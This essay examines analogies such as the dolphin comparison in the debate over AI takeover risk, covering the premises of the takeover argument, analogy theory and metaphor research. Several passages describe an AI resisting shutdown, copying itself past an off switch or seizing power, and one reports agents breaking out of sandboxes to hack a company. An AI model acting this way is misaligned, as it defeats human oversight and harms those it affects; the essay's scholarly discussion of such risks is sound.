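# Dolphins, Gorillas and AI Takeover: Analogies in the Dispute over AI Existential Risk

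## What AI takeover means and how comparisons are used to dismiss it

Some people who doubt that AI could ever take control of the world compare the idea to dolphins taking control. They argue that nobody prepares for rule by dolphins, so nobody needs to prepare for rule by AI. To judge the comparison, readers need some idea of what an AI takeover would be and why anyone expects one.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some writers limit the term to extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes this because extinction is what most people in the current debate have in mind. The paper also rightly criticizes writers on both sides for switching between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" without saying whether they mean different things. The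 wider definition works better for takeover because it covers a world in which everyone is alive but no human has any further say, which is a large part of what people fear.

AI takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe the danger as advanced AI that is "misaligned with and able to overpower humanity". AI could take control and leave people alive, or it could help cause extinction without taking over, for instance if someone used it to make a pathogen. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a slower route, in which smaller AI-related harms weaken economies and political institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. The dolphin comparison is about a rival agent ending up in charge, so it doesn't address extinction without takeover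 or this kind of gradual collapse.

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including mathematics, planning and persuasion. The last two matter here because they are how one gains control. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (July 2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, questions whether superintelligence can be defined well, since there are many forms of intelligence and scores on a set of tasks may not capture them. This doubt is reasonable, but it weakens the concern about takeover less than it seems to, because a system would need only enough of the right forms of intelligence to take control.

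An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. This requires no malice. The usual example is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, got his wish, and then found he could not eat.

### The argument in four premises

People state the argument for takeover risk in different ways, but most versions contain something like these steps:

1. People will build very capable AI, at least as good as the best humans at planning, persuasion and research.
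2. That AI may have aims its makers did not intend.
3. An AI with such aims would have reason to gain power.
4. It could succeed.

If all four premises hold, AI takeover is a real danger. The wording is deliberately weak ("may", "could") because the conclusion is that takeover is a risk, not that it will happen. The Midas problem, the difficulty of saying exactly what one wants, supports the premise about unintended aims. The premise about power rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to stay running and gain resources. For example, an AI cannot finish any task if someone switches it off first.

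In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) reduce the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. That is a much stronger claim, so it is easier to dispute. Swoboda and colleagues include an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI that can improve itself gets better at doing so and quickly surpasses humans. The four premises don't require this. Speed would greatly affect how much warning people get, but an AI that took thirty years to become very capable would still satisfy the premise about capability.

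### Comparisons aimed at a premise, and comparisons aimed at the conclusion

A sceptic can use a comparison to dispute any one of these steps. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the remark that worrying about dangerous AI is "like worrying about overpopulation on Mars", along with a reply. The remark concerns the arrival of very capable AI, and implies that it is too far off to matter, though not that it will never happen.

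The philosopher Maarten Boudry uses dogs to challenge the premise about unintended aims. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, he suggests that people might shape AI much as breeders shaped dogs, by selecting for friendliness and obedience. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) challenges the premise about power by contrasting AI with living creatures. He argues that natural selection is a brutal competition that tends to produce selfish animals, so we should ask whether a frighteningly clever computer evolved that way.

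Richards and colleagues use a comparison with plants to dispute the premise about success. They argue that AI systems cannot maintain themselves without the energy, chips and networks that people provide, so a superintelligence would see that humans are as fundamental to its existence "as oxygen-producing plants are to ours" and would try to preserve them. They use this as an argument against extinction, and it has some force while the dependence lasts. It has much less force against takeover, because a superintelligence could depend on people and still control them, as people do with plants.

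An online forum post, *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, sorts objections by which step of the argument the objector rejects, and its invented labels match the premises fairly well. "Fizzlers" expect AI progress to stall, "Solvabilists" expect developers to give AI the right aims, "Why-skeptics" see no motive for a takeover, and "How-skeptics" see no means.

The dolphin comparison doesn't fit neatly into that scheme. A person who says "you might as well worry about dolphins" dismisses the conclusion as too absurd to examine, without saying which premise fails. Calling takeover science fiction does the same, and so does the title of Lind (2026), *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, though the essay itself is largely a case for governing AI through existing law. Skipping the premises can be reasonable. Moorhouse, who brought up dolphins in the forum thread on *Preparing for the Intelligence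 Explosion* to make a narrower point about prediction, also argued there that one may reasonably distrust a surprising conclusion before finding the faulty step. That seems right, but how much distrust is reasonable depends on how unlikely the conclusion was to begin with, which the two sides disagree about.

### Impossible, improbable, or not worth attention

Scepticism about AI takeover comes in at least three strengths: that takeover is impossible, that it is improbable, or that it is not worth attention now. Each claim needs different support. Showing that takeover is impossible requires identifying a barrier that no future AI could cross. Showing that it is improbable requires estimating its probability, preferably by a given date. Showing that it is not worth attention now requires comparing it with other uses of the same effort and judging whether anything people do today would help.

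It is easy to slide between calling AI takeover impossible and calling it unlikely. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay in Scientific American, Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun wrote that takeover scenarios "reflect a misunderstanding of AI", which sounds like a claim that takeover cannot happen. In the next sentence, they wrote that such scenarios distract from "far more likely risks", which implies that takeover has some likelihood.

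Richards and colleagues are more careful. They call extinction by a rogue superintelligence "not an impossibility" but "extremely unlikely", and argue separately that it should not rank as a global priority beside pandemics and nuclear war. They compare it to an asteroid strike, which has happened before and which governments spend relatively little to prevent. They would still like some research on AI extinction risk to continue. Their move from "unlikely" to "not a priority" relies on a further premise, that institutions have limited money and attention, and a reader could accept their estimate while rejecting that step.

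Whether takeover is likely is a separate question from whether it deserves attention. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) notes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of everyone alive. On that reckoning, even a fairly improbable disaster can deserve work. And a person who thought takeover quite likely might still consider the attention wasted if nothing anyone did could change the odds.

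Flat denials often have conditions. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told CBS in September 2026 that there was "a 0% chance" of 2030 being the end of the world (Hong, 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*). That claim is compatible with fearing a takeover in 2040. LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that AI develops gradually across many fields, so a superhuman AI cannot suddenly appear and dominate humanity (박 [Park], 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, a Korean news report). If he is right about the pace, that would rule out a sudden takeover but not a gradual one.

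The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, gives a different answer at nearly every step. Marcus thinks superintelligence will presumably come eventually, but he does not believe that machines are trying to take over now or will be soon. He has also never seen a convincing account of how even a motivated superintelligence would kill every human. This last doubt is about extinction, and an AI could take over without coming close to killing everyone.

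### Who doubts and who worries

Both camps include leading experts. LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. According to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned. He also has "zero concerns" about recent incidents such as the July 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He blames leaks in the sandboxes, the sealed environments that should have contained the agents.

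The worried side includes several people who run or work at the leading laboratories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, in a September 2026 post that Marcus reproduces. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and promptly announced that he was moving from mathematical research to AI safety. Gowers joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute, though he says he does not know how worried to be.

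*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates ranging from below 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with the long-time AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median estimate was 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

Each camp suspects the other's motives. Huang, whose own company sells AI chips, said the people issuing warnings "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". The science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. If so, this applies to LeCun and Huang as well as to Amodei and Altman, but the premises of their arguments can still be examined.

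### What scholars have made of the popular objections

Gowers describes the debate as a series of layers: the objections that occur to everyone immediately, the standard replies, the replies to those, and so on. Gowers reports rarely getting past the first layer in a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025. Academics have mostly not examined these first objections. Swoboda and colleagues found that criticism of the existential-risk view is common in opinion pieces and interviews but rare in scholarly publications, with a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as one exception. To address this gap, Swoboda and colleagues write out three popular objections as premises and a conclusion and check whether each argument holds up.

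Their "Distraction Argument" is that talk of existential risk encourages hype and investment, gives technology executives a platform, and draws lawmakers' attention to hypothetical harms and away from real ones. They reply that ChatGPT explains the investment better than the warnings do, and that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. They concede that some distraction is possible. Their evidence ends in 2024, before the much louder public argument of autumn 2026, so the evidence on distraction could look different now. Even if the objection is entirely correct, takeover could still be likely, because the objection is only about attention.

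According to the "Argument from Human Frailty", AI endangers humanity only through human failings such as carelessness or malice. Societies already have good reason to reduce those failings, the argument goes, so they need not devote many resources to takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues answer with a dilemma. If "failing" has a definite meaning, some dangers may involve no failing, as when separate research groups each act sensibly but their results combine badly. If "failing" is defined broadly enough to cover every such case, the claim becomes trivial, and working out which failings matter may require studying takeover scenarios after all.

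Under "Checkpoints for Intervention" they group the replies that people can decline to build a dangerous AI, withhold weapons and resources from it, or turn it off. They put little faith in the checkpoints that come after superintelligence exists, because such a system would foresee the off switch and copy itself elsewhere. This answer depends heavily on defining superintelligence as AI that outclasses humans at nearly everything, and is much weaker for an AI that is merely very capable. They also doubt that rivals would cooperate in not building it, and point out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023. Hong reports that by September 2026 Amodei was calling for slower development and Altman had taken up the theme, which weakens the point a little, though asking for a slowdown is still short of stopping.

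Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy offer a broader but coarser survey, which is more useful for cataloguing objections than for judging them. They collect sceptical remarks from interviews, essays and papers and classify them "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". They therefore treat objections as errors before examining them, and Yampolskiy, whose own estimate of the risk is 99.9%, is hardly neutral. They do separate "denialism", which dismisses the danger, from "skepticism", which grants some risk and doubts its extent. But their denialist can also be someone who thinks the benefits of AI far outweigh the risks, so the label covers both a claim about what can happen and a judgment about what is worth risking.

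A newer work, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), has sections on the objections that AI is just software, that it has no body and that extinction scenarios are science fiction. Comparisons get less attention than such objections. None of the three arguments that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct is a comparison. They do quote the comparison about oxygen-producing plants, but they treat it as another checkpoint and answer it the same way as the off switch.

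## How an argument by analogy works and how it sways judgment

Whether the dolphin comparison is any good depends on what makes an analogy good in general, which philosophers have argued about since Aristotle. An analogy starts from a familiar case, the source, and draws a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form:

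1. The source and the target are alike in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. So the target has that feature too, or something like it.

An argument by analogy can't make its conclusion certain, however good the analogy. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid pointed out that, like Earth, the other planets orbit the sun, get light from it and spin on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they have living creatures too. In his argument, Earth is the source, a planet such as Mars is the target, and life is the feature carried over. Mars could still be lifeless even though all the similarities Reid listed are real.

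### Which similarities count

The economist John Maynard Keynes introduced a vocabulary for sorting similarities and differences in 1921, and the philosopher of science Mary Hesse built a theory of scientific analogies with it in the 1960s. The positive analogy is everything the source and target are known to share. The negative analogy is every known difference. The neutral analogy is whatever people know about the source but don't yet know about the target. For Reid's argument, with some modern knowledge of Mars added, the sorting looks like this:

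| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Orbits the sun, spins on an axis | The same |
| Negative analogy | Thick atmosphere, oceans | Thin atmosphere, no oceans |
| Neutral analogy | Has life | Unknown |

The conclusion always comes out of the neutral analogy, since there would be nothing to infer if anyone already knew whether Mars had life.

Some similarities add nothing to an analogy, although John Stuart Mill came close to the view that each similarity strengthens it and each difference weakens it. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "is the same colour as", said of swans, follows the same logical rules as "is the same length as", said of lines. In both cases, if the first matches the second and the second matches the third, then the first matches the third. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but this is no reason to expect lines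 of the same length to do so. A long list of things that dolphins and AI have in common could likewise tell us nothing about how AI will behave.

Hesse set three conditions for an acceptable analogy. The source and target must share observable properties, those properties must be causally linked within the source to the feature carried over, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to the source. For example, physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid, but by Hesse's standard that analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved.

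These conditions are a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its smell of sulphur. Pointed metal attracts the electrical fluid, so Franklin guessed that it would also attract lightning. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this attraction, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his guess as plausible. Franklin could propose a test, however, and wrote "Let the experiment be made." Nobody can safely run such an experiment on AI takeover, so it seems reasonable to ask more of an analogy there than Franklin needed.

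The psychologist Dedre Gentner writes in *Analogy* (2025) that an analogy matches relations, and that the things related needn't resemble each other. Electric current doesn't look like water, but people reason about a circuit (the target) by lining it up with a system of pipes (the source). Once they have lined up the two systems, if a fact fits the pattern in the source but is missing from the target, they project it onto the target as a "candidate inference". People also prefer to match whole systems of connected relations, especially causal ones, over isolated facts, a preference Gentner calls systematicity. She adds that people still have to check the projected inference against what they know about the target.

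A close match doesn't guarantee a strong argument, though. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is frozen today, so it matches Antarctica more closely than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold makes life harder, and the Antarctic microbes survive despite it, so Mars was more likely to support life when it was warmer.

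Paul Bartha, a philosopher who has tried to repair these theories, first requires a clear connection within the source between the features it shares with the target and the feature being carried over. He then asks whether the same connection could hold in the target, which is possible only if no critical difference between the two prevents it.

Bartha's method is easiest to see in geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, one might guess that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Boxes differ from rectangles in many ways, but what matters is whether the reason the square has the largest area also applies to boxes. A rectangle with sides *a* and *b* has area *ab*, and two positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. The same is true of three positive numbers. A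 box with sides *a*, *b* and *c* has faces of area *ab*, *bc* and *ca*. These areas add up to half the surface area, which is fixed, and their product is (*abc*)², the square of the volume. The volume is therefore largest when the three areas are equal, which makes the box a cube and confirms the guess.

How strong an analogy must be also depends on its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analogies meant to make a conclusion probable from those meant only to show that an idea deserves investigation. Charles Darwin used the breeding of domestic animals in the second way. He thought it made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and then checked whether natural selection explained the facts. Someone who compares AI with something dangerous to argue that the danger should be investigated can therefore rely on a weaker analogy than someone who compares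 it with something harmless to argue that no investigation is needed. The first person loses this advantage if they go on to claim that disaster is likely.

### Parallel refutation and the perfect island

All the analogies above are predictive, because they assume that like cases turn out alike. A comparison can also work as a parallel refutation, in which a critic rejects an argument by building another of the same form with an absurd conclusion. *Refutation by Parallel Argument* (2008) gives a simple example. Someone argues that there are probably no moral principles, because people can't agree on what they are. A critic replies that people might not agree on the exact height of a mountain either, yet the mountain still has a height. The critic is using the mountain to show that disagreement alone is a bad reason to deny that something exists, not to predict anything about morality.

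The classic example is nearly a thousand years old. Anselm, an eleventh-century monk and later archbishop, tried to prove that God exists from the idea of a being so great that nobody can conceive of a greater one. *Ontological Arguments* sets out the proof in nine steps, which come down to roughly these:

1. Anyone who hears of such a being understands the words, so the being exists at least in the mind.
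2. It would be greater if it existed in reality as well.
3. So if it existed only in the mind, people could conceive of something greater, which contradicts the description.
4. Therefore it exists in reality.

Gaunilo, a monk at Marmoutier, answered in *In Behalf of the Fool* with a lost island more excellent than every other land. Anyone can understand that description, so the island exists in the mind. An island that exists in reality is more excellent than one that exists only in the mind. If the lost island didn't exist in reality, any real land would be more excellent than it, which contradicts the description, so the island must exist. Gaunilo wrote that if someone offered him this proof in earnest, he wouldn't know which of them was the greater fool.

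Gaunilo's island analogy shows that Anselm's proof fails but doesn't identify the faulty step, and philosophers who agree that the proof fails still disagree about why. The analogy also doesn't disprove God's existence. Gaunilo himself believed in God, and refuting one argument for a conclusion doesn't refute any others.

Anselm had to find a difference between the being and the island. He promised that if anyone could make his reasoning fit anything else, he would find that person the lost island, "not to be lost again". That is more of a boast than an answer, but elsewhere in his reply he argued that the greatest conceivable being can't have had a beginning, as an island can. The modern philosopher Alvin Plantinga offered a clearer difference. However good an island is, another could have more palm trees, so "the greatest possible island" makes no more sense than "the greatest possible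 number". If power and knowledge do have a maximum, the greatest possible being might still make sense.

Plantinga's reply is the right kind, because it names a specific assumption that could hold in Anselm's proof and fail in the island copy. *Ontological Arguments* still rejects it, because the atheist Anselm wanted to convince already thinks the greatest conceivable being is as impossible as the island, and nothing in the proof gives that atheist a reason to treat the two differently. The reply may therefore reassure a believer without persuading the atheist.

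*Refutation by Parallel Argument* argues that such a refutation is stronger the more closely the two arguments match, the more plausible the copy's premises are and the more clearly its conclusion is false. The refutation can therefore fail because a premise is true in the original but false in the copy, or because the two arguments only look alike. A defender of the argument about moral principles could reply that surveyors can settle a dispute over a mountain by measuring it, but nobody can measure a moral principle.

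The refutation can also fail because some people don't find its conclusion absurd. The philosopher Harry Gensler argued that abortion is wrong because people wouldn't consent to having been aborted. Bryan Wilson replied that the same reasoning would condemn contraception, since people wouldn't consent to their own conception having been prevented. Most readers would be reluctant to accept that conclusion, but someone who already opposes contraception can accept it easily.

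A remark like "you might as well worry about dolphins" could be a prediction or a parallel refutation. As a prediction, it means that dolphins are clever and have never taken over, so AI won't either. As a parallel refutation, it means that the reasons people give for fearing AI would equally be reasons to fear dolphins. Supporting the prediction requires facts about what kept dolphins from power. The refutation works only if it uses the reasons people actually give for fearing AI and those reasons also apply to dolphins.

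### Four questions to ask of any comparison

Bartha's account, together with the lesson of the island, suggests four questions that apply equally to reassuring comparisons and alarming ones:

1. Which feature of the source produces the conclusion?
2. Does the target share that feature?
3. What differences between source and target matter to the conclusion?
4. Do equally good sources point the other way?

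Galileo's argument for mountains on the Moon does well on all of them. Through his telescope in 1610, he saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, ahead of the advancing sunlight. On Earth, the same thing happens at dawn because mountaintops catch the sun before the ground around them. High ground in slanting light produces the effect, and light behaves the same way on the Moon. The Moon has almost no air, which would matter a great deal to an argument that birds live there but barely matters to one about shadows. No equally good source suggested that a flat surface would light up in that pattern.

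In a parallel refutation, the source is the copy of the original argument. The first question then becomes which premise the original depends on, and the second becomes whether the copy has an equally plausible premise in the same place.

The fourth question is easy to forget because people usually present a comparison on its own. Plantinga's own proof of God starts from "it is possible that there is an unsurpassably great being" and concludes that there is one, with greatness defined so that such a being would exist necessarily. One can equally start from "it is possible that there is no such being" and conclude that there is none. Plantinga's proof may look impressive by itself, but *Ontological Arguments* points out that when the two are considered together, neither gives anyone a reason to change their mind.

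### Barnett's case against AI risk analogies

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that most analogies for AI risk are chosen in this one-sided way. His examples include Stuart Russell likening AI to a superior alien species invited to be our slaves, Geoffrey Hinton likening an AI takeover to a nuclear war that everyone loses, and the journalist Ezra Klein writing of programmers summoning something they don't understand. Barnett objected that such images make people feel they have a working model of future AI when they don't.

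Barnett says analogies can explain an unfamiliar concept, evoke a picture, or supply an example from a reference class, which is a set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new one is. He doesn't object to the first two uses as long as nobody mistakes them for arguments. He considers the third an argument, but a weak one until someone has looked for all the relevant cases, including those that suggest the opposite.

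Barnett's best example concerns pets. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, said in a podcast interview that training an AI might be like raising a baby chimpanzee or a lion cub, which can be charming when young and still maul its owner as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows a well-raised AI could conceivably turn out badly, but denies that it makes this likely, since the retriever would suggest the opposite. He makes the same complaint about comparing AI training with human evolution when one could compare it with a person's learning over a lifetime, and cites the researcher Quintin Pope's objections to the comparison with evolution.

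Barnett is right about the selection, but the first of the four questions offers a way past the disagreement. Retrievers are gentle largely because people bred them to be, over many generations, and chimpanzees have no such history. The useful question is therefore whether AI training does what breeding did. Cotra had used this sort of test in the same interview when she rejected the comparison of AI with Google Maps because programmers decided what Google Maps should do and wrote the code for it, whereas nobody writes an AI's behaviour that way. Barnett asks people who warn about AI to test their own comparisons as strictly.

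One critic replied that Barnett also relies on analogy. Barnett expects future AIs to be trained on human data, closely inspected and absorbed into ordinary life, and presents this as a straightforward extension of current trends. But these AIs don't exist yet, and calling the extrapolation "straightforward" assumes that the future will resemble the past in the ways that matter. On this view, a forecast without explicit analogies still depends on an implicit one, which is harder to dispute because it is unstated.

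The reply is partly right, since extrapolation does treat present systems as a source and future ones as a target. Present systems are usually a much better source than apes, because developers build new AI systems with methods descended from the old ones, and because each year's systems test the trend. But a system too weak to seize power can't show how one strong enough would behave, so extrapolation is weakest on the point most important to the takeover argument. Another reader suggested a compromise, that anyone who uses an analogy should also offer a plausible rival and explain the choice between them. This seems a good rule, and following it takes only a few extra sentences.

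The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* lists 55 competing analogies for AI, sorted into five groups by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an evolutionary process, "autocomplete on steroids"), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what it is for (a weapon, a companion) or what side effects it has (a pollutant). Some entries, such as "labor substitute", are closer to plain descriptions than analogies, so the count is a little high. The list also wouldn't serve as the reference class that Barnett wants, because most entries have no outcome that anyone could count.

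A predictive analogy can certainly be wrong, although the survey maintains that analogies can't really be "wrong", only more or less suitable for a purpose. That may be so when an official is choosing how to frame a law, but one of the survey's own cases shows how facts can count against a comparison. Artists suing the makers of image generators called these systems collage tools that store compressed copies of existing pictures. Others answered that a generator is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. Which comparison is better depends largely on whether the systems store copies, which people can find out.

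### How comparisons change people's minds

The four questions matter more because people don't reliably think of the most relevant comparison first. In a 2015 experiment that Gentner describes, researchers asked people to write a persuasive analogy about a new situation that matched the plot of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. Experts are better at spotting deeper likenesses in their own fields, and surface likeness often comes with a deeper one, so relying on it isn't foolish. Still, the first comparison people think of may have come to mind because of surface likeness.

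Superficial similarities can also affect decisions. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave political science students an invented international crisis, with details that recalled either the Second World War or Vietnam. The details had no bearing on what the country should do, but students whose version recalled the Second World War recommended stronger intervention.

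The best-known experiments on metaphor are in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), in which Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The "beast" readers leaned more towards catching and jailing criminals, and the "virus" readers more towards tackling causes such as poverty and poor education. But law enforcement was the more popular answer in both groups, as the Institute for Law & AI points out.

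Four online experiments, with between 185 and 347 people each, tested how this worked. Changing a single word, "beast" or "virus", was enough to shift people's proposals. There was no such effect when people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" beforehand and then read a report without the metaphor. The metaphor also influenced which part of the problem people wanted to investigate further when it opened the report, but not when it came at the end, which suggests that it works by affecting how people read what follows. Participants generally said the crime statistics had influenced them most. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) then found an effect even when people chose from a list of policies, and again very few thought the metaphor had mattered.

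Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers failed to find the effect in four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, reported in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a neutral version that called crime "a problem", and in two of the experiments they also asked for people's preferences before the reading. Reading any version of the text made people keener on enforcement. The first three experiments had about a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but under 30% for a small one, so the team made the fourth large enough to detect a small effect too, and still found none.

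A year later, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) reported in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that public opinion on crime had shifted since the early studies, so experimenters needed up-to-date measures of it, and that the metaphors still had an influence. A metaphor can probably shift opinion under some conditions, but nobody has identified those conditions well. The 2011 claim that one metaphor can divide people more than party membership does seems too strong as a general rule.

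Even a large and reliable effect wouldn't show which metaphor was right. Both groups in the Addison experiments had the same facts about the city, so the difference between their answers measured the influence of a word. Crime could be more like a virus than a beast regardless of which word influenced people more. Similarly, if comparing AI to dolphins reassured people and comparing it to gorillas frightened them, either comparison could still be the sound one.

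We have good evidence about which metaphors people use for AI. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 12,933 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, about a thousand a month for twelve months, and asked them to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and give a reason. From 11,790 usable answers they identified 20 dominant metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief. Over the period, the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer by the team's measures. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and people who compared it to a thief trusted it less.

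Together, the metaphors and the perceptions behind them accounted for about a fifth of the variation in trust (r² = 0.21) and slightly less of the variation in willingness to use AI (0.18). Because this was a survey, it can't show whether a friendly metaphor makes people trust AI or whether people who already trust AI choose one. Its attitude questions were about trust and everyday use, and someone could happily use a chatbot every day while thinking a later system might take over.

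## The dolphin comparison put to the test

In March 2025 Moorhouse and MacAskill posted *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. A week later Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, objected that they had passed over AI takeover too quickly. Colbourn thinks takeover is about 90% likely if anyone builds superintelligence. He couldn't see where estimates of around 10% came from, and asked what was supposed to happen in the 90% of cases where, on those estimates, AI doesn't take over.

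Fin Moorhouse answered that one can reject a prediction without describing what will happen instead. If he told someone that dolphins will run the world in 2050 and they disagreed, he could demand that they describe what 2050 will look like. But their failure to do so "doesn't strongly support the dolphin hypothesis".

Colbourn called this something of a straw man. He wrote that the correct reply to the dolphin prediction is that dolphins can't develop technology with their current bodies, which lack opposable thumbs among other things, and can't evolve different bodies by 2050, even with human help. Moorhouse agreed that his example had been "too misleading and straw-man-ish". He kept his original point that describing the future is extremely hard for everyone, so failing at it is poor evidence for somebody else's prediction.

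Moorhouse thinks humanity will more likely than not avoid a full AI takeover, but that still leaves room for a large risk, and in the same thread he called the work going into prevention "embarrassingly inadequate". He was not claiming that fearing AI is as silly as fearing dolphins.

Dolphins taking over the world was already an old joke. The satirical newspaper The Onion published *Dolphins Evolve Opposable Thumbs* in August 2000, and readers brought it up again under Boing Boing's *Incredible dolphin with thumbs spotted in the Ionian Sea*. Khan (2013), in *Yo, Flipper, how's it going?*, reassured readers that "the dolphins aren't taking over the world just yet". A student columnist predicted in The Argonaut's *So long, and thanks for all the fish* that dolphins would soon wipe out humanity.

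None of these jokes is about AI. The journalist Gwynne Dyer came closer in a Canberra Times column from around 2012, but he contrasted dolphins with AI rather than likening the two. He explained that the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge saw a threat "not from very clever dolphins but from hyper-intelligent machines". It is unclear who first used dolphins as a reason not to worry about AI.

The comparison can mean at least three things:

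1. If someone can't describe what will happen instead, that is no reason to believe a bold prediction.
2. AI takeover is as improbable as rule by dolphins.
3. Dolphins are clever and have no power over us, so intelligence alone doesn't bring power.

### Do doubters have to describe the future?

Moorhouse offers a parallel refutation of the argument "you reject my prediction, you can't say what will happen instead, so my prediction is probably right". Replacing AI with dolphins keeps the argument's form but gives an absurd conclusion, so the form is bad. The question about differences is the easiest of the four comparison questions to get wrong here. Thumbs are a real difference between dolphins and AI, but none of the argument's premises concern what the rival can do, so Colbourn's biological point doesn't defend it.

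Probability theory gives the same answer. Evidence supports a prediction only if the evidence is more likely when the prediction is true than when it is false:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance of the evidence if false)

Suppose a doubter has a 95% chance of failing to describe 2050 if a takeover is coming, and a 90% chance of failing if it isn't. These numbers are invented, but they should be close together, because hardly anyone can describe 2050 in either case. Someone who gave a takeover a 10% chance before hearing the doubter fail should raise that to about 10.5%.

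But Colbourn was asking for less than a full description. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 10% should have some idea which of the argument's four steps will fail in the other 90% of cases. If they can't say, even roughly, they probably haven't thought much about their 10%. Moorhouse did point Colbourn to a set of counterarguments by the researcher Katja Grace.

Colbourn had other reasons for expecting an AI takeover, whereas nobody has any for expecting dolphins to rule. Moorhouse's reply removes only one of Colbourn's reasons, so it leaves open whether AI will take over, much as Gaunilo's island left open whether God exists.

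### The forecasts of collapse by 2000

In a footnote, Moorhouse gave a second example, which is better than the dolphins because it really happened. Around the 1970s, some people argued that population would outgrow what the world could support, many basic materials would run out, and a kind of collapse would follow by 2000. Their opponents were right, even though they couldn't have named the particular inventions that would raise harvests and keep the prices of materials fairly level.

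Colbourn replied that those opponents had sound theoretical arguments, and that nobody has an equally sound argument that people can control a superintelligence. Moorhouse thought the dispute was less clear-cut, with serious people arguing on both sides, and doubted that an outsider could easily tell which arguments were unsound.

Neither of them spelled out the theory, but economists would probably start with prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to open new mines, use less copper or switch to another material. Someone who understood this in 1975 could reasonably have expected no collapse without knowing what the new materials would be.

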